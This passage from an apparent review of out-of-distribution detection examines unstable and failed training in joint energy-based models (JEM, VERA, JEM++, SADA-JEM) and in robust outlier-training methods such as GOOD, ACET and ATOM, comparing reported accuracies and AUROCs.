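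*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) addresses a related problem, certifying the detection of inputs that an attacker has altered rather than of outliers. It uses a limit on how fast the gap between class scores can change near the input, and it wrongly rejects fewer ordinary images when the classifier's decisions on them are clearer. The method needs only a score and a limit on the size of the change, so it might extend to outlier scores. For attention-based models, the guarantee depends on the calculated limit being a true upper bound. The method is also looser when the limit applies to each pixel separately, as in the tests of GOOD and ProoD, than when it applies to the total length of the change.

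The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) found little research on provable guarantees for outlier detection and no standard set of attacks for comparing detectors. The studies above, for example, use different attacks. Chen and colleagues alter familiar images and outliers by 1/255, Augustin and colleagues limit the length of the change to 1.0, and Meinke and colleagues alter only the outliers, by 0.01 per value. Adversarial AUROCs from these tests therefore can't be compared with each other.

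## Reports of unstable and failed training

The benchmark scores in the earlier sections come from completed training runs that researchers chose to publish. Researchers seldom report failed runs, and when they do, it is usually in an appendix remark or to argue for a new method. These reports can show that a failure happens, and sometimes why, but not how often.

A training run diverges when its updates grow out of control and ruin the network. A run can also finish but leave a classifier that is much less accurate than an ordinary one. The hardest failure to notice is a run that produces a classifier with normal accuracy but a poor detector, because the problem only shows up when someone tests it on the right outliers. ODIN and GradNorm use a classifier already trained in the ordinary way, so they can be poor detectors but can't make training diverge. Most reports of divergence concern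 JEM, which trains a classifier and a density model in one network.

### How JEM's training breaks down

Grathwohl and colleagues write that the models behind their published results "regularly diverged". They attribute much of this to the density part of the loss, $S_E(\hat x)-S_E(x)$, which compares the energy scores of a generated image $\hat x$ and a training image $x$. Training stays stable while the two scores are in the same range, because the network then has to learn to tell the images apart. But occasionally the buffer of earlier samples returns an image with a far lower score than usual, even lower than that of fresh noise. Its gradient is orders of magnitude larger than those of the other images, and the model diverges.

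They don't explain why the gradient is so large, but one likely reason is that the energy score's last-layer gradient grows with the size of the features. A very low score means that all the logits are very negative, which normally requires large features. If 63 generated images each contribute a gradient of length 1 and one bad image contributes 1,000 in the same direction, the bad image makes up 94% of the total. The loss also has no lower limit, so the network can always reduce it by pushing the bad image's score down further, even though that score is already too low.

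Grathwohl and colleagues tried clipping the gradients, clipping the energies, ignoring images with unusual energies and many other fixes. Some of these may have stopped the divergence, but none stabilised training without harming either the classifier or the generated images. Only a lower learning rate and more sampling steps per update worked consistently, and both slow training down. When a run diverged, they usually first restarted it from a saved checkpoint with a new random seed. This helped less late in training, so they raised the number of sampling steps from 20 to 40.

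Models also diverged late in training when short chains started from noise every time and used no buffer, so an extreme image from the buffer can't be the only cause. These chains needed at least 80 steps per update, which made each update take about 81 times as much computation as an ordinary one. The buffer cut computation by a factor of four, but training became less stable and depended on the buffer's size and on how often chains restarted. No general recipe was found for setting either.

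This account is credible because they are reporting a weakness in their own method. But they don't report how many runs diverged, how many restarts each model needed, or how much the detection results varied between runs. JEM's AUROCs come from models whose training failed at times and needed manual intervention, so a new run could give different scores.

Later attempts to train JEM met the same problem. Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues (2020) report in *No MCMC for Me* that the official code regularly diverged with its default settings, and that finishing a run took several restarts and four times as many sampling steps. Four of the six authors had also worked on JEM, so this report is hardly independent. Sustek, Sadhu and colleagues (2023) provide a more independent one in *Stabilized Training of Joint Energy-based Models and Their Practical Applications*. They followed JEM's procedure on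 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, were "not able to train the JEM model", and printed the published figures instead.

Sustek and colleagues don't describe what they tried, and their paper is an unfinished draft with reminders to themselves still in the text. Their plain CIFAR-100 classifier was also slightly less accurate than the one in the JEM paper (72.0% against 74.2%), so their setup wasn't identical. Their failure shows that JEM is hard to reproduce from its description, though more tuning might have helped.

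Second-hand explanations of instability can differ from the original ones. Yang, Su and Ji (2022), in *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models*, write that JEM had to leave out batch normalisation because it made training very unstable. Grathwohl and colleagues, who introduced JEM, say they left it out to make the network's output deterministic, and that they later trained such models with it "without issue".

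### VERA: a generator in place of the sampling chain

*No MCMC for Me* introduces VERA, which replaces JEM's step-by-step sampling with a second network that produces an image in one pass. The method relies on the identity

$$\log Z=\max_q\Big(\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\big[S_E(x)\big]+H(q)\Big),$$

where $q$ is any distribution over images and $H(q)$ is its entropy, a measure of how varied its images are. For any $q$, the expression in brackets is smaller than $\log Z$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to the model's own distribution. It is therefore largest when the two distributions are equal. Training the generator to increase this expression teaches it to imitate samples from the model. The entropy term is there to stop it from producing only the few images with the highest scores.

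VERA never diverged in these experiments, and it trained CIFAR-10 models 2.8 times as fast as the official JEM code. It also didn't need the random noise that JEM adds to its training images for stability.

However, the first version of VERA classified badly, with an accuracy of 76.1% on CIFAR-10 and 48.7% on CIFAR-100 when classification and density had equal weight. Multiplying the classification loss by 100 raised these to 93.2% and 72.2%, about the same as JEM's, though the generated images became somewhat worse. VERA therefore avoids a problem that stops the run, and a user can fix its low accuracy by changing this one setting.

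JEM's worst published results are in the same paper. Grathwohl and colleagues gave each method ten labelled examples per class and a larger unlabelled set, and used a network without convolutions. On handwritten digits treated as rows of numbers, JEM was 10.2% accurate, about the same as guessing, while training on the labels alone gave 91.0% and VERA gave 98.6%. On satellite data about crops, JEM reached 18.5%, against 87.8% for the labels alone. JEM's sampler settings had carried over from one image set to another, but they evidently failed on these data.

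### Limiting the damage from bad samples

Another way to repair JEM is to keep generating images but limit how much a bad one can affect the update. Yang and Ji's JEM++ (2021) combined a form of gradient clipping with faster sampling and better starting images for the chains, and it also allowed batch normalisation. JEM++ improved on JEM, but Yang and colleagues, some of whom developed JEM++, report that it still regularly diverged on CIFAR-10 in its fastest version, which used five sampling steps. That version was 91.1% accurate, compared with 94.1% for the version with 20 steps.

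The stabilised JEM of Sustek and colleagues changes the weighting. For a training image $x$ of class $y$, it follows the gradient

$$\nabla f_y(x)-\sum_i w_i\,\nabla f_y(x_i),\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{f_y(x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f_y(x_j)}},$$

where the images $x_i$ include both the generated images and the training images in the batch. With only one of each, the whole update reduces to

$$w\,\big(\nabla f_y(x)-\nabla f_y(\hat x)\big),$$

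where $w$ is the weight of the generated image. If the two images have equal logits, $w$ is 0.5. If the generated image's logit is 8 lower, $w$ is 0.0003, so even a gradient a thousand times too large counts for only about 0.3. In JEM, the same image would have had its full effect.

Sustek and colleagues report that this training doesn't diverge. Their models were 93.9% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 75.7% on CIFAR-100, both higher than JEM's published figures. They also used the method to train a model to recognise speech sounds, which they had been unable to do with ordinary JEM.

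But the weighting can keep a run stable even when the network is learning almost nothing about density. If all the generated images are bad, their weights are close to zero, so they have almost no effect on training. Sustek and colleagues also trained a version with no generated images, and it was slightly more accurate, at 94.2% and 76.7%. Stability and accuracy therefore aren't evidence that the network has learned where the data lie. Sustek and colleagues didn't test outlier detection. On CIFAR-100, the calibration error was 11.6%, lower than the 22.6% of their plain classifier but higher than the 4.9% published for JEM.

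### Joint models on tables in 2026

A much broader test of these models appeared in November 2026. d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, trained joint models on 29 sets of tabular data, with five random splits of each. One of them, JEM-SGLD, keeps JEM's sampling and replay buffer, with a separate sampling step for categories. Another, JEM-ED, needs no sampling chains during training. It makes $M$ slightly altered copies $x'_j$ of each row $x$ and minimises

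$$\log\Big(c+\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{S_E(x'_j)-S_E(x)}\Big),$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. This loss can never fall below $\log c$, so once a copy scores far below the real row, there is almost nothing to gain from lowering its score further. With one copy, $c=1$ and a score 8 lower, the copy's gradient again has a weight of 0.0003.

| | Accuracy, 5 larger tables | Accuracy, 24 small tables | Realism, larger tables | Realism, small tables |
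|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, classification only | 85.3% | 82.2% | – | – |
| JEM-SGLD | 82.7% | 83.2% | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| JEM-ED | 85.4% | 82.9% | 0.16 | 0.59 |

Realism measures how hard it is for another classifier to tell generated rows from real ones, and real rows score about 1. Both joint models were usable classifiers, unlike the JEM in the VERA experiments, whose digit predictions were no better than guesses, but here all the training rows had labels. On the small tables, both models gave much better probabilities than the same network without density training, which often gave high probability to the wrong class. On the larger tables, JEM-ED was more accurate than JEM-SGLD and used about a fifth of the computation.

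Even so, this isn't strong evidence that JEM trains reliably on tables. d'Hondt and colleagues average over the middle half of the datasets, which would usually exclude a dataset on which training collapsed. The low realism scores also suggest that the density models are poor, especially on the larger tables. The study's AUROCs measure classification, so they don't show whether these densities can detect unusual rows.

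d'Hondt and colleagues also tried to generate rows from large pretrained table classifiers by reading their logits as energies, without any density training. The sampling chains started from random values and didn't reach realistic rows. This fits the earlier objection to reading an ordinary classifier's energy score as a density.

### Stable training with a poor density

A JEM training run can look successful even when the learned density is badly wrong. Grathwohl and colleagues note that it can be hard to tell whether the model is learning at all, because the normalizing constant $Z$ is unknown. Generated images are an imperfect check because they come from an approximate sampler.

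Such images can be misleading, as the VERA experiments show. Grathwohl and colleagues trained a normalising flow on handwritten digits as if its density had an unknown normalising constant, then used the flow's exact density to check the result. When they trained it with persistent sampling chains, as in JEM, images from the chains looked like digits, but exact samples from the model did not. The average log-density of test digits under this model was −4,207, compared with −1,138 for VERA and −791 for ordinary maximum-likelihood training.

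JEM itself showed another sign of this problem on CIFAR-10, where its sampling chains almost always produced frogs early in their runs and cars late in them. Samples from a fixed distribution shouldn't depend on how long the chain has run, so at least some of these images didn't represent the model's density.

Yang and colleagues tried to improve both the density and the stability. Their method, SADA-JEM, builds on JEM++ and makes two changes:

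- It uses sharpness-aware minimisation. Before each update, the method moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm.
- It trains the density on unaltered images. JEM flips, crops and pads its training images for both parts of its loss, while SADA-JEM does this only for classification.

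SADA-JEM trained stably with only five sampling steps. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy ranged from 95.5% to 96.1%, depending on the number of steps, compared with 96.2% for an ordinary classifier. The table gives AUROCs for the energy score with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set.

| | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| JEM, 20 steps | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM++, 20 steps | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
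| VERA | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| SADA-JEM, 5 steps | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| SADA-JEM, 20 steps | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that JEM and JEM++ detect outliers worse than a standard classifier. For the energy score, this is true of JEM on all three outlier sets and of JEM++ on SVHN and CIFAR-100, but not on CelebA. It isn't true for confidence, where JEM++ had AUROCs of 0.94, 0.88 and 0.90 on the three sets, compared with 0.93, 0.85 and 0.62 for the standard classifier. The weakness is in the density that joint training was supposed to add.

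They think data augmentation is the likely cause. A density model trained on cropped and padded images spreads its probability over a wider range of images, which makes outliers harder to separate. They point out that VERA also left out augmentation and detected outliers better than JEM. But VERA's AUROC of 0.33 on CelebA means it usually ranked faces as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 photographs, so leaving out augmentation is not enough. Grathwohl and colleagues ask whether sampling chains have a benefit that VERA loses.

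When Yang and colleagues removed augmentation from the density part of JEM++, the FID of its generated images (a distance from real images, so lower is better) fell from 37.1 to 12.9, while accuracy hardly changed. Adding sharpness-aware minimisation then raised accuracy from 93.6% to 96.0%. They don't report AUROCs for these intermediate versions, so it's unclear from this test which change improved detection. Increasing the number of sampling steps from 5 to 20 also raised SADA-JEM's AUROC on CelebA from 0.82 to 0.95.

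Yang and colleagues say that earlier energy-based models used augmentation partly to keep training stable. If augmentation weakened JEM's outlier detection, adding it to stabilize a diverging run could have made the detector worse.

SADA-JEM training diverged after the second epoch when one variant of its sharpness-aware step used too large a step. Yang and colleagues say that images of 224 by 224 pixels need more sampling steps, so training on ImageNet takes too much computation for now. All their detection results are for images of 32 by 32 pixels.

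### Failed runs of GOOD, ACET and ATOM

Methods that train on outliers also fail at times, especially those designed to withstand attacks. Meinke and colleagues trained GOOD, the classifier with certified low confidence around outliers, on CIFAR-100. They used the published code with the settings that had worked on CIFAR-10. Accuracy stayed below 25%, compared with about 77% for a plain network.

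The same three people had developed GOOD, so unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely explanation. But they don't report retuning it for a hundred classes, and other settings might have worked better. They also say that GOOD's training sometimes fails in general. ProoD's small discriminator trained very stably and would have needed only 100 of the 1,000 epochs they used. The difference may arise because GOOD needs a separate bound on every pair of classes.

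ACET and ATOM mostly failed in a less visible way. Meinke and colleagues found that ACET training sometimes produced almost no robustness. Their ACET network for CIFAR-100 was 73.0% accurate and had an AUROC of 97.8% on unaltered SVHN images, the highest of any method they tested there. Under attack, its AUROC fell to 0.7%, a failure that a benchmark without attacks would have missed. ATOM's robustness varied too, and its more robust network, the one for CIFAR-100, also lost the most accuracy.

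Meinke and colleagues changed the network, the training outliers and the size of the attack when they retrained these methods, which may have caused some of the failures. They argue that retraining isn't the cause, because the published models do even worse. This holds for ATOM, but the published ACET network for CIFAR-10 withstood attacks far better than their retrained one. ACET can evidently work on CIFAR-10, but its success depends on training details that these experiments don't isolate. They didn't run ACET or ATOM on ImageNet-sized pictures because the search for altered outliers would have required too much computation.
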